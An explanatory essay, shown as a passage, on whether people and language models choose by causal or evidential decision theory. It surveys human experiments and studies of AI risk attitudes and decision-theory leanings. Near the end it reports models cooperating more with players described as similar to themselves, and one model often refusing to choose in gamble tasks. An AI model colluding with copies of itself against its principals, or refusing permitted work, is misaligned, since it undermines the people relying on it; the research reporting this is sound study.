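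The formula also does not specify whether a person values a rule for the results it causes or only for the results that tend to accompany it. Someone who thinks hard only about difficult choices will notice that hard thinking often accompanies bad results. If they learn only from this association, they may stop thinking hard, even though doing so kept the results from being worse.

### Centaur

Centaur, a model that the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and colleagues released in 2025, predicts human choices without any theory of how people make them. They started from Llama, a language model made by Meta, and trained it further to predict what participants would do next in written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and many other tasks, and included more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people.

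In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the models psychologists had built for that task, including prospect theory. It also predicted well after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story. People tended to respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions were less certain.

As in the tests of the priority heuristic, the response times are weak evidence about mental processes, because close decisions are slow whatever method people use. The Debrief's *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* notes that Centaur predicts a person's final choice. Centaur doesn't specify what the person looked at first, what they compared or when they stopped.

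Jeffrey Bowers and other critics tested Centaur outside the situations it was trained on. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. A model of human memory should fail where people's memory fails, and Centaur's success at predicting ordinary experiments did not guarantee that it would. In another test, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. Someone who understood the new instructions would have given that answer every time, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made in the original task. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice, which can be enough to predict the next answer without representing the task.

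Centaur still predicts choices well despite these failures, but they show why good predictions aren't an explanation. An explanation of how people choose should also let us predict what they would do if something changed, such as the instructions or the number of digits. Centaur is much more accurate than the weighted sums that reproduced radiologists' judgements, but like them it predicts without explaining.

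Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues used it to study an experiment in which people chose between two products on the basis of experts' ratings. They had another language model suggest a strategy from the data, which was to count the favourable ratings and follow the best expert if there was a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this strategy didn't. In those cases, people had often followed the best expert against the majority. The researchers revised the strategy to combine two rules that psychologists already knew, equal weighting and take-the-best, and it then predicted about as well as Centaur.

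Erev and colleagues object to the opposite mistake of excusing a theory's bad predictions because it helps us understand people. They doubt that anyone learns much about behaviour by understanding a model that predicts it poorly. They suggest a competition that would reward both understanding and prediction. Entrants would describe their model on one page, and independent judges would use that page to work out what the model predicts for new problems. A model would score well only if the judges got its predictions right and those predictions matched people's choices. Centaur would fail the first requirement, and the priority heuristic would fail the second. Prospect theory and BEAST might do reasonably well on both.

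## Whether people choose by causes or by correlations

In nearly all the experiments so far, participants chose between gambles whose odds they had read or learned by sampling. In ordinary decisions, people also have to judge how their choice is related to what will happen. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree only about how to make that judgement, so even a perfect model of choices between gambles would not show which theory people follow.

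### From acts to gambles

One can think of a choice as having two steps. The person first turns each act into a gamble by assigning a probability to each possible outcome, then values the gambles and picks the best one. Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, note that research has divided along similar lines. Behavioural economists have mostly studied how people value outcomes, while the philosophers' debate between causal and evidential theory is about the probabilities.

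An evidential reasoner judges how likely an outcome is using P(outcome | act), and a causal reasoner uses P(outcome | do(act)). Expected utility theory, prospect theory and the priority heuristic are about the next step, choosing between acts given those probabilities.

Suppose a gene makes people like tea. The organisers of a study have already tested every participant for it and will send $100 to each one who has it. Half of them have it, but none of them know their own result. Each participant chooses tea or coffee, and gets an extra $5 for choosing coffee. Of those who choose tea, 80% have the gene, compared with 20% of those who choose coffee. The choice doesn't affect who has the gene or who gets the $100.

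An evidential reasoner sees tea as offering an 80% chance of $100, and coffee as offering $5 plus a 20% chance of $100. A causal reasoner puts the chance of $100 at 50% with either drink, so coffee is worth $5 more.

| Way of valuing the gambles | With evidential probabilities | With causal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Tea 80, coffee 25: choose tea | Tea 50, coffee 55: choose coffee |
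| Prospect theory | Tea 35, coffee 19: choose tea | Tea 24, coffee 28: choose coffee |
| Priority heuristic | Tea is less likely to pay its minimum: choose tea | Equal chances of the minimum, so go by the largest prize: choose coffee |

(The table treats dollars as utilities, uses the 1992 formulas for prospect theory, and ignores the priority heuristic's restriction to difficult choices.)

In this example, the choice depends on which kind of probability the person uses, not on how they value the gambles. In the common-ratio experiment, it depends instead on how they value the gambles, so whether they violate or obey independence doesn't show which kind of probability they would use when their acts and the outcomes have a common cause.

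### Choices as interventions

Psychologists who study the first step have mostly argued that people reason causally. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed that people making a deliberate decision build a simplified causal model of the situation and imagine intervening in it. In a diagram of the tea example, with arrows from causes to effects, one arrow runs from the gene to the drink and another from the gene to the $100. When someone imagines choosing tea, they delete the arrow into the drink, because their decision now determines what they drink. No path then connects the drink to the $100, so they conclude that choosing tea won't help them get it.

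Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that causal decision theory should be about interventions, as Hitchcock (2016) recounts. The psychological theory is therefore close to the claim that people follow causal decision theory, at least when they turn acts into gambles.

*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support the theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between acts and outcomes.

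A problem from their earlier work shows the method. Participants read that 82 of 100 men who help with housework are in good health, compared with 32 of 100 men who don't help. One group also read that housework provides daily exercise. The other group read that men who care about equality tend to care about their health too, so they both do housework and eat better. Participants were then asked whether a friend who wants to be healthier should start doing housework. About 70% of the first group said yes, but only about a quarter of the second did. Both groups had the same statistics, so the causal explanation must have made the difference.

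This is weaker evidence against evidential reasoning than it seems, because an evidential reasoner takes everything they know into account. The statistics describe men who do housework for the usual reasons. The friend would be doing it for his health, which is little evidence that he cares about equality. An evidential reasoner who noticed this would also tell him not to bother.

Philosophers make a similar point, called the tickle defence. In the tea example, a person who notices a craving for tea already has the evidence that choosing tea would have given them. If the choice adds nothing to that evidence, an evidential reasoner takes the coffee and the $5.

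In Hagmayer and Sloman's last two experiments, participants treated choices much as they treated interventions. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes the fourth experiment, which used two causal models of the same three variables. In one, an act causes a second event, which causes an outcome. In the other, the second event causes both the act and the outcome. The two models can produce the same correlations.

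When participants learned only that the act had occurred, they thought the second event equally likely under both models. When someone had chosen the act deliberately, or had been forced into it, they thought the second event more likely under the model in which the act caused it. This is correct for an intervention, because forcing an effect to happen gives no evidence about its usual cause.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't treat deliberate choices as signs of their usual causes. But if someone thinks this way about a choice, P(outcome | act) and P(outcome | do(act)) are the same for them, and the two theories recommend the same act. An experiment can separate the theories only if people believe that their choice is a sign of something even though they are making it deliberately. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor is right about deliberate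 choices.

Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, found that people can recognise interventions without always getting the probabilities right. They used a model in which one cause has two effects, and varied how common the cause was. If someone produces one effect deliberately, the chance of the other should still depend on how common the cause is. For example, if the other effect occurs exactly when the cause is present, its chance is 20% when the cause is present in 20% of cases and 80% when it is present in 80%. Participants' estimates were similar for choices and interventions, as Hagmayer and Sloman's theory predicts, but didn't reflect how common the cause was. Participants seem to have used the arrows in the model without calculating P(outcome | do(act)).

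In *Causal Reasoning in a Prediction Task with Hidden Causes*, Ortega, Lee and Stocker had five people bet repeatedly on the colour of a ball. A hidden factor influenced both the colour and another feature of the game, which participants sometimes set themselves. Four of the five learned to treat that feature as a clue to the hidden factor only when they hadn't set it. The fifth person bet as if they had set it in every round. The sample is tiny, but the experimenters could estimate each person's beliefs from hundreds of bets.

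### Learning what causes what

In the housework problem, participants only had to read what caused what. Nichols and Danks asked whether people could learn causes from examples and use that knowledge to choose. They showed 48 students a series of plants, some treated with one or both of two fertilisers. The students then picked a fertiliser and won $1 if their own plant bloomed. When only one fertiliser worked, 45 of the 48 chose it. When both worked, 39 chose the stronger one.

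The students chose well, but not necessarily by thinking about causes, because evidential reasoners would have made the same choices. Nothing else in the examples influenced both the choice of fertiliser and the blooming, so the blooming rate seen with each fertiliser was also the rate that applying it would produce. When both fertilisers worked, plants bloomed 70% of the time with the stronger one and 50% of the time with the weaker one.

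Meder and Hagmayer (2009), in *Causal Induction Enables Adaptive Decision Making*, designed a better test. They asked 60 students to get bacteria to produce as much vaccine as possible by switching on two genes, A and B, each of which was worth 100 points when active. Over 100 rounds, students could apply one of two substances or do nothing, and then saw which genes became active. The better substance usually switched on both genes, but for different reasons:

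- In the chain group, the substance switched on A, and A then switched on B.
- In two common-cause groups, the substance switched on A and B separately, and A had no effect on B.

In all three groups, students learned to use the better substance about three-quarters of the time. The experimenters then introduced a new substance that always switched on A and did nothing else directly. Students made ten more choices without seeing any results. In the chain group, A switched on B 75% of the time, so the new substance was worth 175 points on average, compared with 131 for the old one. In the common-cause groups, the new substance was worth 100 points, and the old one was worth 130 in one group and 152 in the other.

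Students in the chain group chose the new substance 7.8 times out of ten on average, compared with 4.2 and 3.3 times in the common-cause groups. Past payoffs can't explain this difference, because nobody had tried the new substance. The correlation between the genes can't explain it either, because in the group that averaged 3.3, B was active in 75% of the rounds in which A was active, as in the chain group. Someone who relied on that correlation would have expected 175 points from the new substance and switched to it.

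The experiment gave students a strong hint, since B became active one second after A in the chain group and at the same moment as A in the other groups. But students still had to notice it and see that it mattered for a choice they hadn't expected to make. When the experimenters later showed them diagrams of both structures, between 70% and 85% of each group picked the right one.

In Hagmayer and Meder's *Repeated causal decision making* (2013), people used their existing causal beliefs to interpret the results of their choices, and revised those beliefs accordingly. This goes beyond learning which option has worked best, because people can reuse a causal belief when the options change.

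### Familiar problems

People already have causal beliefs about most everyday decisions, and new causal information doesn't always help. *Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) reports an experiment in which 337 Americans answered questions about body weight, retirement savings and diabetes. One question described a woman with diabetes who felt shaky after a longer run than usual. The right advice was to drink ordinary soda, because her blood sugar was low. Participants chose the best option 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% when they read some and 50.1% when they saw it in a diagram.

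Participants often relied on things the diagrams left out, such as side effects, what they would find easy, or a feeling that doctors prescribe too many drugs. They did best when they relied entirely on their own knowledge or entirely on the information provided, and had more trouble when the two only partly agreed. Deciding that a diet is too hard to keep up is also a judgement about what an act would lead to, so relying on such knowledge doesn't suggest that they were reasoning evidentially.

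*Treating symptoms or root causes* (Müller, 2026) used trimming horses' hooves as its topic because most people know little about it. Participants saw diagrams of how various treatments worked. More detailed diagrams made them slightly less sceptical of treatments that dealt with the root cause, but they still preferred those that only fixed the symptoms. That preference can be reasonable if people doubt each step by which a treatment is supposed to work. A treatment that depends on three steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works about half the time.

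People can also see a cause where there is no correlation. In a typical experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, 80 of 100 patients who took a medicine recovered, as did 16 of 20 who didn't take it. The recovery rate is 80% in both groups, yet participants on average conclude that the medicine works. One explanation is that they assume the untreated patients were less ill to begin with. In a recent study with a similar scenario, participants made this assumption unprompted. If it were true, an equal recovery rate would be evidence that the medicine helped.

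Even when people misjudge the effect of an act, they may be thinking about causes. Their causal model may be wrong, or may include things the experimenter never mentioned.

### Not knowing what the other player did

The best-known evidence that people sometimes choose evidentially comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Eldar Shafir and Tversky reported it in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). They had 80 students play a series of games for points that they could exchange for money, with a different opponent each time. In one typical game, players who both cooperated got 75 points each, and players who both competed got 30. If only one competed, that player got 85 and the other got 25. Competing therefore earned a player more whatever the other one did.

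Students usually chose without knowing their opponent's move, but sometimes they learned it first:

| What the student knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had competed | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

Students cooperated in 37% of cases when they didn't know the other player's move, and in 16% and 3% of cases when they knew it, depending on the move. So in at least 18% of cases (37% minus 16% and 3%), a student must have competed against both known moves but cooperated when the move was unknown. This seems to violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since these students would have competed whichever move they learned the other player had made.

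Evidential reasoning would explain the pattern if students took their own cooperation as a sign that the other player would cooperate too. With the payoffs above, cooperating has the higher evidential value if the two players make the same choice more than 57% of the time. Students who already know the opponent's move would compete, because their own choice would no longer be evidence about it.

An evidential reasoner who chose this way wouldn't be violating the sure-thing principle. Decision theorists apply the principle only to circumstances that are independent of the act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether this independence must be causal or statistical. The opponent's move is causally independent of the student's, but an evidential reasoner may not regard it as statistically independent.

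Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 students a version of Newcomb's problem. They told the students that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices and predicted the next one. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of previous participants who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Taking only the second box therefore had an evidential value of 230 points, compared with 62.5 for taking both. 65% of students took only the second box.

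Shafir and Tversky thought that people often fail to think through what they would do in each possible case, which they called nonconsequential reasoning. They also suggested that people may act as if their choice could influence the other player or the contents of the box, without believing that it can. They did not conclude that people follow evidential decision theory.

Shafir and Tversky's best evidence came from choices that evidential reasoning couldn't explain. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, they asked students to imagine being offered a cheap holiday just after a hard exam. Of those who imagined passing, 54% would buy the holiday, as would 57% of those who imagined failing. Of those who imagined not knowing their result yet, only 32% would buy it, and 61% would pay a $5 fee to put off the decision until they knew. Evidential reasoning can't explain this difference,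 because buying a holiday isn't a sign of having passed an exam. Shafir and Tversky suggested that students who had passed could buy it to celebrate and those who had failed could buy it to cheer themselves up, but those who didn't know lacked a clear reason. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues replicated this result in 2021, but could not replicate a similar one about playing a gamble twice.

A lack of clear reasons could also explain some of the cooperation. While the other player's move is unknown, a student may think about which outcome would be best for both players. Learning the move draws the student's attention to their own payoffs. Rachel Croson found in 1999 that people cooperated less if she first asked them to guess the other player's move. This fits Shafir and Tversky's account better than the evidential one, because an evidential reasoner would already have thought about what the other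 player was likely to do.

Other explanations are possible. Some students may have cooperated out of fairness and resented an opponent they knew had competed. But fairness wouldn't explain why so few cooperated with an opponent they knew had cooperated. Researchers have also reproduced the pattern with a model in which people imagine only a few of the possible outcomes. Careless answers could account for part of the 37%, but not for a 65% majority in Newcomb's problem.

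The Newcomb result is the stronger evidence for evidential reasoning because no other player could benefit from a student's choice, and the students had read the statistics that an evidential reasoner would use. Some students may still have had causal reasons for their choice. For example, they may have suspected that the program could respond to what they did. The experiment measured only what students chose, not what they believed about the box.

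### Choosing a good sign

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) found that students kept an arm in cold water for longer or shorter after exercise, depending on which they had been led to think was a sign of a healthy heart. *Effort denial in self-deception*, by Hagmayer, Sloman and Philip Fernbach, offers an explanation that fits the causal model theory. It proposes that people are often unsure how much they control what they do, so they can try harder to bear the pain, tell themselves that they aren't trying, and then take the result as good news about their health.

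In one of their experiments, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this was supposedly a sign of how good their skin would be in future. Their ratings of their own effort went the other way, as if they were denying that they had tried. They would have had no reason to deny it if they had been content to choose an act as a sign, so the denial suggests that they, too, thought a deliberate act was poor evidence. Such denial doesn't explain choices in Newcomb's problem well, because nobody there can pretend that they aren't choosing.

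### Repeating what has paid off

Someone can also make evidential choices without thinking about evidence. Suppose a person keeps a rough average of how well each act has turned out and repeats the act with the best average. If they try each act often enough and the situation doesn't change, each outcome counts in proportion to P(outcome | act), so the average approaches the act's value in evidential decision theory. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) applies this reasoning to problems like Newcomb's. A person who tried both options repeatedly would find that taking one box pays far more on average, and would come to do so even if they had never heard of the predictor.

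This way of learning matches causal reasoning when nothing influences both the act and its outcome. The two can come apart when something does. Suppose half of a person's headaches are bad and half are mild, and they mostly take a pill for the bad ones:

| | Bad headaches | Mild headaches |
|---|---|---|
| How often they take the pill | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of recovery by evening with the pill | 40% | 90% |
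| Chance of recovery by evening without it | 20% | 80% |

The pill helps with both kinds of headache. If the person took it for all their headaches, they would recover from 65% of them by evening, compared with 50% if they never took it. But because they save it mostly for bad headaches, they recover 45% of the time when they take it and 74% of the time when they don't. If they chose by comparing the 45% with the 74%, they would stop taking the pill.

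Keeping separate averages for bad and mild headaches would solve the problem. Deciding at random for a while would also solve it, because taking the pill would then no longer be a sign of a bad headache. An evidential reasoner who noticed how bad today's headache was would also take the pill. Repeating what has paid off therefore leads to the same choices as evidential decision theory only for someone who has no other relevant information or who keeps separate averages for each kind of situation.

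Repeated choices can also change the correlations a person learns from. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example by the economist Ran Spiegler. A supplement hides a harmless symptom of a disease, but a woman believes that the symptom causes the disease. When she rarely takes the supplement, the symptom and the disease go together, so she thinks the supplement helps and takes it more. If she took it all the time, she would never see the symptom, the correlation would disappear, and she would conclude that the supplement was useless. She may therefore settle on taking it some of the time.

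Ambuehl and Huang tested predictions of this kind in 2025. Participants' choices shifted in the predicted directions, but by much less than predicted. Their beliefs also didn't fit any single causal diagram, or mixture of diagrams, that they could have used to interpret the data. This is evidence against a strict version of the causal model theory, in which people always reason from a consistent diagram.

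Most people probably use both methods. In the first 100 rounds of Meder and Hagmayer's experiment, students could do well just by repeating what had paid off. They needed to think about causes only when a new option appeared and the feedback stopped. The same student might learn to take one box after a long series of Newcomb's problems, which would look like evidential reasoning. In the common-cause group, that student might then refuse the new substance, which would look causal. The student would be using past payoffs when they were available and causal beliefs when they weren't, rather than following either theory in general. People seem to switch rules in a similar way when they value different gambles.

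### When the label is justified

To call someone a causal or an evidential reasoner is to predict how they will choose across many problems, including new ones. It takes several choices to support such a prediction. Small changes to the tea example show which choices would be informative, again treating dollars as utilities:

| Change to the example | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
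| The organisers ignore the gene and hold a draw after people drink, giving tea drinkers an 80% chance of $100 and coffee drinkers 20% | Switches from coffee to tea | Still chooses tea |
| The gene no longer affects taste, so half of each group have it | Still chooses coffee | Switches from tea to coffee |
| The payment for coffee rises from $5 to $70 | Still chooses coffee | Switches from tea to coffee |
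| The story is about exam results and library books, with the same odds and payoffs | Still chooses the option like coffee | Still chooses the option like tea |

The first change alters the causal structure but not the correlation, while the second does the reverse. Someone who passes only one of these tests could be using a simpler rule. For example, a person who always chooses tea would behave like an evidential reasoner after the first change.

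Changing the payment for coffee helps rule out such explanations. An evidential reasoner chooses tea as long as coffee pays less than $60, the difference in value between an 80% and a 20% chance of $100. If the correlation were weaker, so that 60% of tea drinkers and 40% of coffee drinkers had the gene, that limit would fall to $20. A causal reasoner with no preference between the drinks chooses coffee for any payment at all. Someone who still chose tea when coffee paid $70 would probably just like tea.

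The experimenter also has to know what participants believe. They may not trust the stated odds, may guess from their own tastes whether they have the gene, or may suspect that the drink affects the payment. Any of these could make an evidential reasoner choose coffee or a causal reasoner choose tea. Asking participants for their probabilities would help, but the question might change how they choose, as it seems to have done in Croson's experiment.

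The evidence about people meets some of these conditions. The causal structure changed people's choices in stories about housework and bacteria, and one of the bacteria groups had a key correlation that was the same as in the chain group. Researchers have studied payoffs less. In another of Nichols and Danks's experiments, participants could make a flower bloom either by applying fertiliser, which added nitrogen to the soil, or by adding nitrogen directly. Of 16 who read a description of how this worked, 11 chose the fertiliser, which paid $3 and worked 60% of the time, over the nitrogen, which paid $1 and worked 80% of the time. Those 11 weighed the prize as well as the odds, but both causal and evidential reasoners would do that.

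These results support the view that people usually treat a deliberate choice as an intervention when they have a clear idea of what causes what. They give much less support for calling any particular person a causal reasoner, because most of them compare groups, and different people took part in the different experiments. For example, nobody knows whether the students who took one box would also have told the friend to start doing housework.

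## Whether trained AI models follow a causal or an evidential rule

Researchers would have to give one person many versions of a problem to classify them as a causal or an evidential reasoner, and that person would remember the earlier versions. A language model, an AI system trained to continue text, normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

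Causal and evidential decision theory differ only in how they turn acts into gambles, which is the first step of a choice. The second step, valuing the gambles, can also affect whether a model follows either theory. If a model's choice between two ordinary gambles depends on which is presented first, its choice in Newcomb's problem may also depend on the order of the options, and then neither theory would describe it.

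### Choosing the higher average

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then usually train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, and train some models further to work through problems, especially mathematical ones. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, call the models with this further training reasoning models and the others conversational models. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same three pairs of gambles, and varied the order of the options, whether the sums were gains or losses, and several other details.

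The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly took the gamble with the higher average payout. Across all the versions, their choices correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an agent that always takes that gamble. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.14 for people. The figure for people is low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the higher average payout.

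The conversational models didn't choose like people either. Claude Haiku came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42. The order of the gambles and whether the sums were gains or losses had a strong effect on these models and a much weaker one on people. Mathematical training seems to explain much of the difference between the two kinds of model. For example, the ordinary version of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, but the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models.

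Later models have mostly moved in the same direction. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which they varied from 5 to 15. They then estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. It was 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. (An agent that simply takes the higher average also gets about 9.5 by this method, because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens.)

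Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded the question in 37 ways and tried adding 31 sentences, such as one about a financial advisor who would review the answer. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Those for Claude Opus 5 differed by about 0.9 tokens between wordings, even with the most extreme fifth excluded. They differed by 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Opus 5 was also more cautious than the others, and its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose at all. So models don't all end up maximising payouts as they improve.

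The researchers think that most newer models are steadier because they calculate the averages. This is plausible, but a model that does so follows a much narrower rule than expected utility theory, which lets an agent value a second $100 less than the first. The study also used only even odds, so it doesn't show whether these models would make the common-ratio switch or give too much weight to small probabilities.

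### Past results and requests for reasons

In some versions of their gambles, Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results. Instead of a 70% chance of $100, for example, a model might see 15 payments of $100 and five of nothing. This resembles the experiments in which people learned the odds by pressing buttons, except that the models only had to read the results.

All the leading models chose the gamble with the higher average less often when they read lists of results instead of stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only a little, while the conversational models changed a lot and became more like people. The human participants chose the higher average more often when they read lists. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because 20 results are a small sample and can make the worse gamble look better. But among smaller models that anyone can download,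 even the reasoning models changed a great deal. Their skill at comparing stated odds didn't fully carry over when they had to work out the odds from a list.

Asking models for reasons also changed their choices. Most conversational models came closer to maximising payouts when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. When they had to give a mathematical justification instead, they often moved part of the way back. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may respond to a request for mathematics by writing more without reasoning better. More than half of the reasoning models gave much the same answers whatever explanation was required. Researchers who ask the other models to explain why they chose a gamble may therefore be changing the choice.

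### Fitting utilities to a model

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to find a utility function for each of six small models. They had the models choose between random gambles, fitted many kinds of curve to the choices, including prospect theory's, and tested the best one on new choices:

| Model | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained only to predict text | 70% |
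| The same model after training to follow instructions | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained only to predict text | 75% |
| The same model after training to follow instructions | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical version | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 | 60% |

Training a model to follow instructions made it choose more as if it had stable utilities. Reasoning training seems to have had the opposite effect. This is surprising because Ge and colleagues could predict most reasoning models' choices almost perfectly, though their task was easier because it had only three pairs of gambles. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models sometimes never reached a final answer, or recommended different options for different circumstances.

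Even a theory that fits a model's choices well may reveal little about what the model values. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to their data, and the two fitted about equally well but gave incompatible accounts of human tastes. In the first, people and GPT-5.1 had the same curve for money (an exponent of 0.87) and almost the same weighting of probabilities, and they differed mainly in that people chose more randomly, especially with losses. In the second, the human exponent was 0.04, which would mean that people hardly care whether they win $10 or $1,000.

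Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, explains why this is hard to avoid when the odds aren't stated. Helzner estimates how reliably an agent takes the option with the higher expected utility, much like η in Peterson's models, along with the agent's beliefs and utilities. In simulations, Helzner could recover the reliability well but learned very little about the beliefs and utilities. An agent that flags an insurance claim as suspicious may think that fraud is likely, or may think it unlikely but very costly to miss, and a realistic number of choices isn't enough to tell which. Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and notes, as Friedman and Savage did about people, that an agent can conform to expected utility theory without carrying out its calculation.

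### Losses, and what models report about them

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested nine models for loss aversion, using gambles of up to £12. On a scale where 1 means that losses and gains count equally, the estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. Five of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) gambled at least 94% of the time when the gamble had the higher average payoff, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Llama 4 Maverick gambled at similar rates in the two cases, 32% and 23%.

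The researchers also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses, which is the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single list, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money, and the difference between gains and losses shrank, vanished or reversed.

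These ratings didn't reliably predict the models' choices any better than the sums of money did. A model may therefore report that it would barely mind losing £10, yet bet as though losing £10 were as bad as winning £10 is good. Any test that relies on a model's self-reports could go wrong in the same way, including a test of whether it favours causal or evidential reasoning.

### Caution in other settings

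A label is useful only if it predicts what a model will do in a new setting. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, sort hospital patients by urgency and manage investments. In each task, the model first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose how boldly to act. The ratings let the researchers distinguish a cautious model from one that rates the same situation as more dangerous.

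The six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4) ranked in the same order of boldness in the hospital and investment tasks. Grok 4 was the most cautious in those tasks but the boldest in the drone task, where the other five kept the same order. Leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results overstates the agreement. But if the order in the drone task had been random, there would have been only about a 4% chance of getting a perfect match by removing one model, whichever it was.

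Some of a model's caution carries over from one setting to another, but how sharply the models responded to rising danger did not carry over in the same way. We can use a ranking to predict which of two models will be more cautious, but not how cautious either will be.

Mikaelson and colleagues found a different kind of consistency in GPT-5.6 Sol and several other recent models. These models treated realistic stories as arithmetic problems, and what was at stake or any legal and moral constraints made little difference to their answers. This makes them easier to predict, but users won't always want it.

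### Knowing a theory and favouring it

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for testing language models on problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test skill by asking, for example, what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, and decision theorists agree on the answers. Others test attitude by asking what the model itself would do, and decision theorists disagree about the answers to these.

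A skill question and an attitude question can be about the same story, such as two copies of a program playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The skill question might ask what a causal decision theorist would do in the program's place, and the correct answer is to compete. The attitude question might ask what the model itself would do. Its answer would be hard to interpret without the skill questions, because a model that confuses the two theories could cooperate by mistake.

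Oesterheld and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and others. The models differed a lot in whether they leaned towards causal or evidential answers, but each was fairly consistent across different types of question. The more skilled models tended to favour the evidential answers. This could have happened even if every model had the same leaning, because the more skilled ones would express it more reliably. But a model's overall skill still helped to predict its leaning after the researchers accounted for how well it understood the particular story it was asked about.

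*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the trend again when testing Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also lists a decision theory evaluation among its alignment tests. Across all the models tested by 2026, the correlation between skill and rejecting the causal answers was about 0.8. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

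Nobody knows why Anthropic's newer main models lean more toward the evidential rule. The leaning has risen almost exactly in step with release dates, so anything that changed steadily from one model to the next could be responsible. More skilled models may favor the evidential arguments, or developers may have trained newer models on more writing by people who take one box.

It is also unclear whether "evidential" is the right name for this leaning. Under a third theory, functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. This theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory on nearly all of the dataset's questions. When asked directly, models typically favour functional decision theory or a close relative, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered that it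 did *not* endorse evidential decision theory. The scores are good evidence that these models reject causal answers, but much weaker evidence of what they accept instead.

The answers can also change with the wording. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes when given Newcomb's problem in the usual way, and one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Its first answer may have been partly a report of what philosophers think.

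### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. This score was given in the prompt and was not based on any measurement. Each model made each decision ten times.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o competed almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random throughout. The others responded to the score in three different ways:

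| Models | As the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always competing at 0% to always cooperating, which they reached at between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Competed at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated more often up to 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, then fell back to never cooperating |

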